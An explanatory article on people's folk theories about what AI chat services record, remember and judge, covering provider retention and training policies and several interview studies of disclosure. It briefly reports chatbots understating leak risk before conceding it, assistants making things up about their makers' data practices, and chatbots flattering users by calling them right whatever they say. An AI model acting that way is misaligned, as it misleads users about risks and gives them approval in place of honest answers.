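# What people believe AI assistants record, remember and judge, and how it changes what they disclose

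## Folk theories, disclosure and what chat services do with conversations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply in ordinary language to what people type or say. They usually run on a company's computers, so the company receives each message before the assistant replies. About half of American adults say they have used an AI tool, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center study cited in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). People tell these assistants about their symptoms, family quarrels, debts and half-formed legal plans. The companies publish rules about what they may do with the messages, but Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a legal comparison of five consumer services, points out that these rules are scattered across dense documents that most users will never read. So people mostly rely on their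 own idea of what happens to their messages, and that idea affects what they are willing to say.

A *folk theory* is an informal, often partial explanation that people use to make sense of a system and decide how to act towards it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the person who holds it. Researchers and policymakers have folk theories too, sometimes alongside a correct technical account. A *mental model* is a person's picture of how a particular system works inside, such as where a chat message goes after the user presses send. Someone who pictures chats as files on their own phone has an incorrect mental model. If they conclude from it that deleting a chat erases it completely, that conclusion is a folk theory.

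Psychologists and anthropologists had used both terms for decades before research on social media made them common in the study of technology. In the mid-2010s Motahhare Eslami and other researchers interviewed Facebook users and found that many did not know that software chose which posts they saw. Some had concluded that friends were hiding things from them. Users who knew about the software had their own explanations of how it worked, and some liked or hid posts to steer it. The explanations were often wrong, but they were worth studying because they changed what people did.

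Folk theories about assistants affect *disclosure*, whereas those about news feeds mostly affect what people click. Disclosure here means telling the assistant something about oneself, whether in a statement, a question or an uploaded file. Questions count because they reveal a lot. For example, asking how long a particular drug stays in the blood suggests a reason for asking.

### Three beliefs, and what to check them against

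People can believe that the assistant or its maker records what they say, that the assistant will remember it later, or that the assistant or somebody behind it judges them for it. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true without the others. For example, a company can keep a copy of a chat that the assistant will never be able to recall, and software can score a message for signs of abuse without carrying anything over into the next conversation.

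Beliefs about what assistants record and remember can be checked, within limits, against what providers say they do in their current policies and help pages. A policy describes what a company reserves the right to do, and a right to read chats is not evidence that anyone read a particular one. Christakis worked from published documents and on-screen settings and did not audit the companies' systems. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders do not really know what companies remove from chats before training on them.

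Users can't reliably find out what a chat service does with their conversations by asking the assistant. In February 2026 Christakis asked all five chatbots whether unpublished ideas from a chat could leak to other users. Each first called the risk very low or negligible, then acknowledged that it was not zero. Language models also make things up, including about their makers' data practices, so a user who checks a belief this way may form a new folk theory.

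Beliefs that an assistant judges its users are harder to check. Lin argues that current models have no unified beliefs or intentions. If that is right, a model cannot think badly of anyone, though philosophers may disagree. Providers do run automated systems that flag and score conversations, and their staff may read some of them. A user of the major services is therefore right to believe that something assesses what they write, even if they are wrong to believe that "Claude thinks I'm a terrible mother". People who feel judged will hold back whether or not anything is judging them.

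### From the chat window to outsiders

**The text the model receives.** Before each reply, the service combines its standing instructions, the conversation so far and anything it has looked up, and passes this text to the model. Lin calls this contextual memory. Its maximum size is called the context window, and the model cannot use earlier material that the service leaves out. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed during ordinary use. So when a user corrects an assistant, the correction becomes part of the text for that chat but doesn't change the model.

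Lin describes two opposite mistakes about an assistant's memory. One is to think that it adds every chat to a growing record and keeps all the user's secrets. The other is to think that it starts from nothing each time and that any continuity is an illusion. Both overlook the logs, user profiles and documents stored outside the model, from which the service can copy material back into the model's input. Lin recommends asking where the product stores the information, and under what policy, instead of whether the model remembers it.

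**Saved history.** The list of past chats in the sidebar is the visible part of that outer layer. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, chats stay in the account until the user deletes them, and archiving a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it. If ChatGPT has saved an upload to the user's file library, deleting the chat does not delete the file.

**The memory feature.** This is a function that carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT's version can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains, though it does not hold on to every detail. The controls are full of traps for anyone with a simple mental model:

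- Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.
- Deleting the memory does not remove the words from the old chat.
- Turning memory off leaves the past chats in place, and if the user turns it on again later, ChatGPT may build new memories from them.
- The option "Don't mention this again" cuts down on references to a fact without deleting its source.

The summary that shows users what ChatGPT remembers may leave things out. With memory switched off, OpenAI may still use limited context from a user's chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

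Temporary chats stay out of the history and create no memories, but some can use existing memories. In August 2026 OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* stated that temporary chats would not do this. By October OpenAI was saying that users could choose, before starting a temporary chat, whether it would use existing memories. A user's belief that was accurate in August could therefore have been inaccurate by October, even if the user had done nothing.

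Retention is the provider's storage of conversations on its own systems, whether or not the assistant can recall them. It is the layer least visible to users. The retention periods below are for consumer accounts and come from OpenAI's policy and help pages and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| Event | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The user deletes a chat | Gone from the account at once, and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone from the history at once, and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days, with exceptions |
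| The user allows training | De-identified copies can outlast deletion; no stated period | De-identified copies for up to 5 years |
| The user rates an answer | The whole chat may go to training; no stated period | Data tied to the rating for 5 years |
| The provider finds a breach of its rules | Possibly longer than 30 days; no stated period | Flagged chats for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 |

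OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within thirty days, but it may keep them longer for security or legal reasons. In 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against the company ordered it to keep consumer chats that it would otherwise have erased, which affected a very large number of people. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the data. Still, for some months, even careful users who had read the thirty-day rule and relied on it were wrong about when their chats would be erased.

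**Training.** According to Christakis's summary, all the major providers now train on consumer chats by default, though DeepSeek's documents leave the default unclear. Anthropic was the last of the five to do so. Until September 2025 it did not train on consumer chats unless the user had sent feedback. It then added a setting and required existing users to choose. *Is my data used for model training?*, published by Anthropic, says users "choose to allow" training, while Christakis describes the setting as on unless the user turns it off. Both descriptions fit, but they would give readers rather different impressions of who decided.

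Opting out does less than many people assume. It applies to future training and cannot pull a conversation back out of a model that has already learned from it. Anthropic may use chats that its safety systems flag to train safety models even if the user has opted out. At OpenAI and at xAI, the maker of Grok, one click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button makes the conversation available for training despite the opt-out. At Google the difficulty is of another sort, because the setting that stops training on Gemini chats also stops Google from saving them to the user's history. (It still keeps them for up to 72 hours.)

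Some users fear that a model will repeat their secrets to a stranger. Training happens in periodic runs, so this cannot happen immediately, but models do memorise some of what they train on. Christakis cites researchers at Stanford and Yale who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book. They gave the model the start of a passage they already knew, which a stranger looking for someone's private chat would usually not have. There appear to be few publicly documented cases of mainstream chatbots leaking private conversations in this way.

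**Human review.** Every provider in Christakis's comparison reserves the right to have people read conversations. Only Google, with Gemini, warns users of this in the chat interface. OpenAI lists four purposes for which authorised staff or contractors may open a user's content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support and fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these. The belief that nobody reads these chats is therefore wrong about what OpenAI permits, though it may well be true of any given chat.

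**Release to outsiders.** OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets the company share users' information with contractors and government authorities. OpenAI may also alert the parents of teenagers with linked accounts if it detects a serious safety concern. It may share data with authorities to meet a legal obligation, to protect the public's safety, or where it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken the law or its own rules. These terms allow a *referral*, in which a provider chooses to give a user's conversations or details to the police without a legal demand. Such terms can also matter in court, as they did in the Heppner ruling on whether a defendant's chats with an assistant were confidential.

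OpenAI says it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. But in February 2026 it began testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans in the United States, and Christakis reports that past chats and stored memories help select the advertisements when memory is on. A user who sees an advertisement related to last week's worry may reasonably but wrongly conclude that OpenAI told the advertiser about it. Claude remains free of advertisements, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

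### When an employer provides the account

Business accounts have different training defaults from consumer accounts. OpenAI does not train on content from its business products unless the organisation opts in, and the same is broadly true across the industry. Retention rules differ less between the two kinds of account. Anthropic applies the same thirty-day deletion rule to commercial products that save chats, and the same two-year and seven-year periods to material that its systems flag.

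Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies. Even this arrangement changed on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic began keeping prompts to its most capable models for 30 days for safety work, on every platform that offered them, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Companies objected, and Anthropic reversed the rule within three months, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Consumers have no comparable way to bargain over retention.

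The administrators of a ChatGPT business account can access its users' content, according to OpenAI. Someone who believes that the office account is more private than a personal one is therefore right about training but wrong about their employer's access. OpenAI may also tell an employer that a personal account exists if someone opened it with a work email address.

### Why the same person may say more, or less

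It would be convenient if people who worried about recording simply said less to machines. But a person deciding whether to confide in an assistant is also deciding not to confide, for the moment, in a human being, who has disadvantages too. Privacy researchers describe the decision with a rule of thumb called the *privacy calculus*. In a simple version, a person discloses if

B > J + p × L

where B is the benefit the person expects from disclosing, J is the cost of the listener's judgement, p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the information reaches someone it shouldn't, and L is the loss if it does.

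Here is an invented example, in arbitrary units. A man values advice about his drinking at 5. He puts the chance of exposure at 0.02 and the loss at 100, because he drives for a living, so the expected loss is 2. Telling a human adviser would also cause him shame, which he counts as a loss of 4. The total is 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, so he keeps quiet. With a machine the shame is only 0.5, so the total is 5 − 0.5 − 2 = +2.5 and he tells it everything. If he then reads a news story about chats turning up in a court case and raises his estimate of the chance of exposure to 0.05, the total falls to 5 − 0.5 − 5 = −0.5, and he stops using the chat for this.

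He will talk to the machine as long as he puts the chance of exposure below 0.045, and to the human adviser only below 0.01. The machine's break-even point is much higher, but when the possible loss is large, a rise of a few percentage points in his estimate is enough to stop him confiding in it, even if the assistant and its policies have not changed.

The three beliefs affect different terms in the sum. Believing that the company records chats raises p, and believing that the assistant judges raises J. Believing that the assistant remembers does not by itself predict whether someone will tell it more or less. Memory makes the assistant more useful, since the man would not have to explain himself again next month, which raises B. But the subject may also come up again, perhaps while his daughter is borrowing the account, which raises J and p.

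A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful speech or other lawful behaviour, such as asking a question, because they expect someone to watch or punish them. Christakis argues that the chilling effect and its opposite, telling a chatbot far too much, have the same cause. People can't work out how a service will handle their words, so they guess, and some underestimate the risk while others overestimate it. This seems right as far as it goes, and it implies that clearer rules would not reliably make people more open. People who had underestimated the risk might sensibly say less once they understood it.

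One weakness of the calculus is that hardly anyone does the sum or could put a number on the loss. Another is that it uses a single p and L for every possible leak, regardless of who finds out. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a rival account, *contextual integrity*, in which who finds out is central. Under this account, privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about a miscarriage expects the nurse to know. If an advertiser learns of it, that breaks the norms of the consulting room, even if the patient loses nothing measurable.

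Nobody has settled which setting's norms apply to assistants, a problem that contextual integrity reveals and the privacy calculus hides. A search engine gets fragments, such as "headache nausea". A chatbot, Christakis observes, gets the whole story, including the three weeks of headaches, the wife who doesn't know yet and the specialist the user can't afford. The conversation reads like one with a doctor or a close friend, but the terms are those of an online service. Two users can both understand the policies correctly and still react differently, because one who assumes a doctor's norms will find much of what they allow shocking, while one who assumes a search engine's norms may be untroubled.

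### Acting so as to teach

Some people think the system learns from them, and they may act on that belief, much as Facebook users liked and hid posts to train the feed. They may correct an assistant's mistakes long after they have got what they needed, or rate its answers conscientiously. They may also withhold their best work so that the system won't learn from it. The calculus then includes a benefit or drawback of disclosure that is unrelated to the answer.

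The providers' policies partly support this belief. A correction does not change the model's weights during the chat, but if the memory feature is on, it may affect later replies to that user. A rating can have a wider effect because it may be used in *preference training*, in which a company trains a model to produce answers that people rate more highly or choose over others. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The provider also receives the conversation along with the rating. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, although it removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out. A user who rates one reply may therefore also submit personal details from much earlier in the conversation, such as what they said about their divorce.

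## Interviews on how people think assistants store, remember and learn

Researchers often study what people think happens to their chatbot messages by asking them to sketch it during an hour-long interview. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this with 19 people in July and August 2023 for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* Eighteen participants used ChatGPT and one used Microsoft's Bing chat, most of them at least weekly. The group, led by Zhiping Zhang at Northeastern University in Boston, recruited them through the website Prolific and its own acquaintances. It left the word "privacy" out of its advertisements to avoid attracting mainly people worried about privacy. The paper lists participants' ages and technical backgrounds but not their countries. Each participant talked through at least three of their own real conversations, then drew what the system did with their words.

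### How ChatGPT answers, and how it learns

Four participants had little idea how ChatGPT produces an answer. They described a message going in, something happening and a reply coming out, which one put down to "some kinds of magic I don't know". This description is hard to call wrong, but it includes no step where a copy of the message could be stored. Two of these participants were also among the only four people in the study who never trimmed or disguised what they typed. One of them thought it acceptable to share research data that included other people's full names.

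Eight participants thought of ChatGPT as a super searcher. They believed it picked out their keywords, looked them up on the internet or in a database, and combined the results. This was mostly wrong in 2023, when the model usually generated answers from its weights and the current conversation. It is partly right now that assistants routinely search the web, though the model still writes the answer. Seven of the eight left out or altered personal details, or asked only general questions, as someone might when using a public search engine.

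Six more people, all with technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that generates its reply word by word, partly by chance. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues call this the "stochastic parrot" picture, after a phrase popularized by critics of language models. The participants were broadly right about the model, but Lin argues that the phrase describes a training objective and leaves out the product around the model, including its search tools and stored records. A user can understand how ChatGPT chooses its next word without knowing whether OpenAI keeps a log. One of the six replaced the document names in a script with placeholders before pasting it in, which protects the names whether or not there is a log.

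The drawings also contained two ideas of how people's messages improve the system. Eight participants thought their messages were used only to judge whether an answer had been good. One imagined reviewers marking old answers as good or bad and deciding which to reuse. This resembles preference training, but it leaves out that the words a person typed can go into training along with the rating, so a later model may memorise them. One woman who had given her zip code to get advice on relocating couldn't see how it could ever affect an answer to somebody else.

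Ten participants thought their messages were used to train the model, which was true by default then and still is. One of them pasted an unpublished paper into ChatGPT a sentence or two at a time so it would not remember the whole thing. This may make it a little harder for a model to memorise long passages, but OpenAI still received every sentence.

Two of the ten believed they were training a private version of ChatGPT that only they used. One had noticed its answers getting much better during a conversation, which happens because the text of the chat grows. The other was reluctant to share her account in case other people's questions spoiled the training. ChatGPT had no memory feature at the time. Now that it has one, her precaution makes good sense, even though her explanation was wrong. She also hesitated to show ChatGPT her short stories because it might pass her ideas on to other users.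 This contradicts her belief that her version was private, but both beliefs made her cautious.

Only three participants raised memorisation before the interviewers did. One of them had typed a classmate's name into a coding assistant and watched it fill in the classmate's school ID number. When the interviewers explained the risk to the other sixteen, four became more worried, and three of those said they might change what they shared. Most of the rest believed that they hadn't shared anything sensitive, or that nobody could connect what they had shared with them. One participant felt safe because strangers who saw her details in an answer couldn't tell whether they were true.

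Zhiping Zhang and colleagues also studied what people had typed, using 50,496 ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to March 2023 that users had shared through a browser extension called ShareGPT. Some of these users may not have expected their chats to appear on a public website. The researchers used software to flag possible personal information, then read 200 of the flagged conversations, deliberately favouring those with the most flags. Only 106 contained any personal information. Because of how the sample was chosen, this figure cannot be used to estimate how common such disclosures are.

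The chats show carelessness that people might not report in an interview. Someone left two phone numbers in code that ChatGPT could have fixed without them. Another person pasted in an email exchange about a housing complaint that included a staff member's name, address and number. A third asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist and gave more specific details with each round of advice. One user was more cautious and replaced every name with a placeholder before asking for help with messages from patients.

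### What people think memory is

ChatGPT gained its memory feature in 2024. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about the feature. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up stored text and adds it to the model's input. The group, led by Shuning Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recruited participants through online questionnaires and interviewed them by video call in Chinese. The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly students. The researchers describe four ways of understanding memory but do not count how many people held each.

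Some participants thought ChatGPT's memory was a temporary buffer that kept things within one chat window and lost them when the user opened another. This is fairly accurate for an assistant without a memory feature, but wrong once the feature is on. The precaution that follows from this belief is to start a new chat. Participants did this mainly to free ChatGPT from an instruction it had got stuck on, which often works. It fails as a way to keep a secret, because a new chat can draw on saved memories and old conversations. Shuning Zhang and colleagues expect people with this belief to disclose more, because those people think the details will disappear. A temporary chat that uses no existing memories comes closer to what these users want.

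Others thought that remembering meant adding their conversations to the model's training data, where they might become part of what it tells everyone. A participant who studied design worried that this was happening "from the very beginning". ChatGPT's memories are notes about one user, stored separately from the model's weights. But OpenAI may use both chats and memories for training if the user has left the model-improvement setting on. People who confuse memory with training may change the wrong setting, because turning memory off does not stop OpenAI from training on the chats, and opting out of training does not clear the memories. People who think a detail is already part of the model may also not look for a way to delete it.

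A third group, often people with some technical experience, thought that ChatGPT actively summarises what it reads and keeps the useful parts. A software engineering student thought that it extracted certain points and put them in a separate "memory". This is the closest of the interview accounts to OpenAI's own. It is wrong only if the person assumes that the extract replaces the full chat, which also stays in the history. People who think this way may worry about what the system infers. One participant was sure that ChatGPT could tell his profession from his questions, which leaving out his job title would not prevent. Several wanted to approve or edit memories as ChatGPT created them. Another participant had switched the feature on but never opened the page for managing it.

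The rest said they didn't know how memory worked. One wasn't sure that ChatGPT had any, and another thought it was a feature for uploading documents. An AI researcher had never used it. Knowing more did not necessarily make people more trusting. The software engineering student doubted that deleting a memory on screen would remove it from OpenAI's database. The student was partly right, since the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

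### Who receives the data when a chatbot books a hotel

*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines where people think their data goes when an assistant uses another service to handle a request. The researchers interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, five in person and the others by video. Each participant used a fake identity and a script of prompts to book a New York hotel twice, once with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and once with ChatGPT, which used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. The researchers stopped each booking just before completion and asked the participant to draw where the data had gone.

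The drawings for Gemini fell into four types. The last column sets each of them against how such services work.

| Role of the chatbot | People | Path of the data | What the drawing gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | 4 | User, chatbot, parent company | Treats Gemini and Google as separate holders with separate standards |
| Medium | 4 | User, chatbot, parent company, booking service | Treats the chatbot as a mere window onto Google, though it also processes the request |
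| Representation | 4 | User, chatbot and company as one, sometimes a booking service | Hides the other firms that handle a booking, such as payment processors |
| Agent | 9 | User, chatbot, booking service | Leaves out the company that runs the chatbot |

For ChatGPT, all 21 people drew the agent, but OpenAI, which received every message, did not appear in the data flow they drew. The Expedia logo was probably a major reason, as participants had noticed it on the screen and already knew the company. Hardly anyone had noticed the Google Hotels logo in Gemini.

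Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, and only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues link the difference to people's simpler picture of ChatGPT. Their participant table gives reason to doubt this, because eight of the nine people who drew an agent for both services worried about Gemini and only three of them worried about ChatGPT. Something other than the drawing must explain that gap. It could be Google's reputation, or that Gemini appeared to make the booking itself while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish. Six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive.

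People who pictured an assistant the same way did not always take the same precautions. Two people regarded Gemini and Google as one and the same. One refused to give Gemini any payment details because of Google's record on privacy. The other already knew the company, so she wasn't very concerned about sharing hers. Both judged Gemini by their opinion of Google, but they had different opinions of Google.

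Other participants preferred to go straight to a travel site that already had their details. This keeps their card number from the chatbot, but if someone plans the whole trip with ChatGPT and then pays on Expedia, OpenAI still has the dates, the companions and the reason for going. Nothing in the agent drawing would remind them of that.

### Where the pictures come from

In focus groups, Li, Kim and Lou (*Into the black box*, 2026) found that laypeople build these theories from their own experience with chatbots, comparisons with familiar things, and technical terms they hear, such as "machine learning". The theories shape how people interact with chatbots.

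The interviews contain examples of the last two. The woman who believed she had a private version of ChatGPT had inferred this from experience. Six of Zhiping Zhang's participants were misled by a comparison. They expected the training opt-out to work like a browser's private window, covering some conversations and not others, but it applied to the whole account. Temporary chats have since given people something closer to what they imagined. Another participant felt safer with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, than with ChatGPT because "that's offline". Copilot also ran on remote computers, but it appeared inside a code editor, which people think of as being on their own machine.

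### What people do to protect themselves

The most common precaution in these studies is to withhold information. Fifteen of Zhiping Zhang's 19 participants had left out, altered or generalised personal information. One woman asking for career advice named another college in her university system instead of her own, so that the advice would still fit. Another participant took the personal details out of an email before asking ChatGPT to revise it, and put them back afterwards. Shuning Zhang's participants were happy for ChatGPT to remember coding formats and the key points of a textbook, but not bank card numbers, political views, a home address or unpublished research.

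These methods work even if the person's theory is wrong, because a provider cannot store, remember or train on a name it never received. But they also lead to worse answers. One man who wanted financial advice could not bring himself to mention his income or his children, got an answer too general to be useful, and gave up on the conversation.

One of Shuning Zhang's participants rejected the memory feature and wanted each request to be independent of the others. Five of Zhiping Zhang's participants avoided using ChatGPT for certain tasks. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study of 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health, many participants found privacy policies inaccessible, skipped or skimmed them, and kept using the chatbots without taking any precautions. Eleven of the 21 held the manufacturers chiefly responsible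 for protecting their data, and six said it was up to users.

Participants in Zhiping Zhang's study made little use of provider controls. Fourteen had not heard that they could opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training. In August 2023, the opt-out switch in the settings also turned off chat history, which discouraged several participants from using it. OpenAI offered a separate opt-out form that left chat history on, but it was linked from a help article and no participant found it on their own.

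All of these precautions except the refusals require some foresight, which people often lack. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the information into 15 categories, some of which, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, do not appear on conventional lists of sensitive data. Xu and colleagues point out that a temporary chat does not help someone who regrets a disclosure afterwards, because the user has to choose it at the start. That leaves deletion, which depends more than any other precaution on knowing where the copies are.

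### Deleting the chat and leaving the memory

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT to help him prepare for a job interview that his employer doesn't know about. ChatGPT saves a memory that he is looking for a new job. The next day he deletes the chat, but the memory remains. A month later, with a colleague beside him, he asks ChatGPT to write a short biography for the company website, and ChatGPT offers to tailor it to recruiters.

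He deleted the conversation because he was worried about ChatGPT bringing the subject up. Deleting it removed the transcript but did nothing to prevent this, since OpenAI still keeps saved memories separately from chats. His precaution would have made sense if memory were a temporary buffer held in the conversation, because the memory would then have been deleted too.

If he had instead deleted the memory and kept the chat, ChatGPT could still have found the job interview by referring to his past conversations. In a short help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, OpenAI tells users to delete both the memory and the chat. Its fuller instructions add the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps, so he would have had more to delete or disconnect if he had uploaded his CV or linked his email.

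Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, tried asking three assistants to forget information, along with similar requests. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it mentioned the fact in the next exchange. Another fact was removed from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories, and Copilot replied that it would not retain it, but the fact came back because it was still in the chat. Gemini lets people delete individual prompts, but the information remained in Gemini's own replies. These are worked examples and don't measure how often such requests fail.

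The Gemini case shows why deletion is difficult even for someone who knows exactly which message to remove. In one of Ohrimenko's conversations a user says that they live in Paris, and the model acknowledges it. Deleting those two messages leaves two later replies from which a reader could still work out the city. Whenever a message m is in the model's input, the reply may carry some of m's content, and so may any reply that the model writes with that one in view. To be sure of removing m, the service would have to delete the whole set

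D(m) = {m} ∪ D(r₁) ∪ D(r₂) ∪ …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are all the replies that the model wrote with m in its input. If the model sees the entire conversation each time, that means every reply after m. Ohrimenko's remedy is a system that gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages and records which ones it used, so that fewer replies depend on any one of them. Hardly any user could be expected to work through this chain by hand.

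### What a few dozen interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are good for finding the range of people's beliefs and the reasoning behind them. A survey that asked "Does ChatGPT remember you?" would have missed the woman who guarded her account so that others wouldn't spoil its training. Researchers usually continue until new participants stop adding ideas, as Zhiping Zhang's group did. Xu and colleagues, who collected written accounts, recruited 50 more people after new categories stopped appearing, to check that their list still fitted. This is decent evidence that the researchers found most of the beliefs held by the kind of people they recruited.

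One person who qualified for Zhiping Zhang's study withdrew over concerns about sharing sensitive data, so the most guarded users are probably missing from the sample. Shuning Zhang's participants were young, educated and living under Chinese regulation. Her group suggests that people in Western countries may be more cautious, but it interviewed nobody there.

The interview counts are very weak evidence of how common a belief is. In one study, 8 of 19 people saw ChatGPT as a super searcher. Even if they had been a random sample of users, which they were not, the share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. Larger studies do suggest that some of the mistakes are widespread. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites work by Malki and colleagues in which many participants had wrong expectations about deleting data and opting out of training.

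It is even harder to tell whether the beliefs cause the behaviour. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues list which participants held each view and which took precautions, so the groups can be compared. Seven of the eight who thought their messages were only a quality signal had left out, disguised or generalised personal details, as had eight of the ten who thought their messages were training data. This comparison gives no sign that believing messages were training data made people more careful, though a real effect could easily go undetected in such small groups. Some participants may also have formed their theories after the habits those theories seem to explain. One drew her diagram, called ChatGPT a black box, and added that she had never thought about it before.

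## Interviews on whether assistants judge their users

People have very different ideas about where their messages go, but most who talk to researchers about confiding in an assistant say it does not judge them. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people with AI companions in early 2025, recruiting them through a paid research site and a Reddit forum for users of Replika, an app that provides an artificial friend or partner. One Replika user found it easier to confide in than friends because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you".

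People give at least four reasons for believing that AI assistants don't judge them, some much better than others: an assistant has no feelings, doesn't know anyone they know, never tires of them, and can't use what they say against them.

### Why people think a machine does not judge

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, looked most closely at chatbots' lack of feelings. In the summer of 2025, they interviewed 21 Americans recruited through Prolific and screened for having felt empathy from a chatbot. Participants said empathy involved understanding someone, sharing their feelings, caring about them, expressing support and helping. Most thought a chatbot could understand, express support and help, but could not share feelings or care.

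One man said he could tell ChatGPT more because it had no genuine empathy, so he would not feel embarrassed. If it cannot care about him, it cannot be disappointed in him, which is a good argument that it feels no contempt. But a system without feelings can still assess people, as the providers' automated safety scores do. Another participant, by contrast, said she would be less open about her trauma with a chatbot that seemed fake or robotic.

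Companion users often mention that the machine has no social ties to them. The Replika user saw no risk of the companion "telling somebody", because it had never met anyone they knew. But another of Chiu and Foote's participants pointed out that people have a reason to keep secrets, since giving them away loses friends. A chatbot lacks that reason because it has no friendship to lose. A third participant followed the rule for talking behind someone's back, and told the companion nothing about other people that would be upsetting to say to their faces.

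Chatbots don't get tired of listening, which matters most to people who have the same trouble week after week. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, recruiting them through printed flyers, a TikTok video and professional and community networks. One woman told the chatbot things she kept from friends and family, because people "get fatigued" if someone is always complaining. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, heard much the same from 20 companion users in at least eight countries, recruited from eight Reddit forums. One used a companion at two in the morning for worries that felt too repetitive to take to a friend.

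These people mainly fear being a burden, which is close to a fear of judgement because nobody wants to be known as the friend who always has problems. They are right that a language model has no patience to exhaust, but if the memory feature is on, the service may keep notes on a complaint for much longer than a friend would remember it.

The belief that a machine cannot use a confession against anyone is the weakest of the four. A participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study valued the "complete lack of judgment or recourse" for honest thoughts, apparently meaning that nothing would come of them. But other people can use the record and courts can demand it, even though ChatGPT itself will not bear a grudge. Another participant felt no shame with the chatbot but said that anyone who wanted to know all of the participant's deepest fears could log in and read the questions.

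The same participant felt judged when talking to a real person "even though they're not judging". The relief came from having no other person there. A blank notebook, which also can't judge but doesn't answer, might have brought just as much relief.

Shame is one of several reasons for choosing a machine, and it may not be the most common. Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, emailed a survey to known users of Ash, a chatbot made for emotional support. Of the 1,261 who completed it, 395 wrote about their experience of therapists or why they had never seen one. The researchers found shame or stigma in 74 of these answers. One respondent was embarrassed because "guys should have it together". Cost appeared in 96 answers and difficulty getting an appointment in 69.

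People who mentioned shame rated Ash's helpfulness 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale than others did, after adjustment for age, gender and comfort in discussing mental health, but they did not use Ash more. In a further analysis, the gap was 0.62 points among people who had already seen a therapist and 0.03 among those who had not. Some of those who had seen a therapist may have disliked how it felt to confide in one. The survey asked about therapists, so it shows that some people feared human judgement, but not whether they thought Ash judged them. Two of the paper's four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

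### Approval that can feel like manipulation

People who say that a chatbot doesn't judge them often go on to describe one that approves of them. A woman in Vecchione and colleagues' study said the chatbot would tell her she was right whatever she said. Participants called this "glazing", and many had given the chatbot standing instructions to stop. One participant wished the chatbot would argue a little more, since not all of their ideas could be brilliant.

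Constant approval is also a judgement, though a favourable one. Some people who believe that machines don't judge may only mean that one has never judged them unfavourably. If so, the belief depends partly on how companies currently train their assistants, and a blunter model could weaken it. One of Cao and colleagues' participants liked a chatbot to agree with her when she was venting, but did not think it would be good if it took her side against her husband, and she could not control when it agreed with her.

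On Character.AI, an app for role-playing with characters that other users have created, people can be hurt when a character stops being approving. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 posts from the app's Reddit forum, written between October 2022 and March 2025. One user had set up a scene in which an unfaithful partner was trying to make amends. The character instead said that the user hadn't been enough for it, and the user began to cry. The user knew this was fiction, but the line touched on an insecurity they already had.

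Some people also try to manage what a companion thinks of them. A few of Chiu and Foote's participants worried that certain revelations would change how it responded, and some deleted conversations from its memory to control what it "knew" about them. This is *self-presentation*, adjusting what one says or does to make a good impression on whoever seems to be watching. Most of the participants did not think the companion was conscious. They may simply have wanted pleasant replies, which would be a sensible reason to edit its memory even if it has no opinions.

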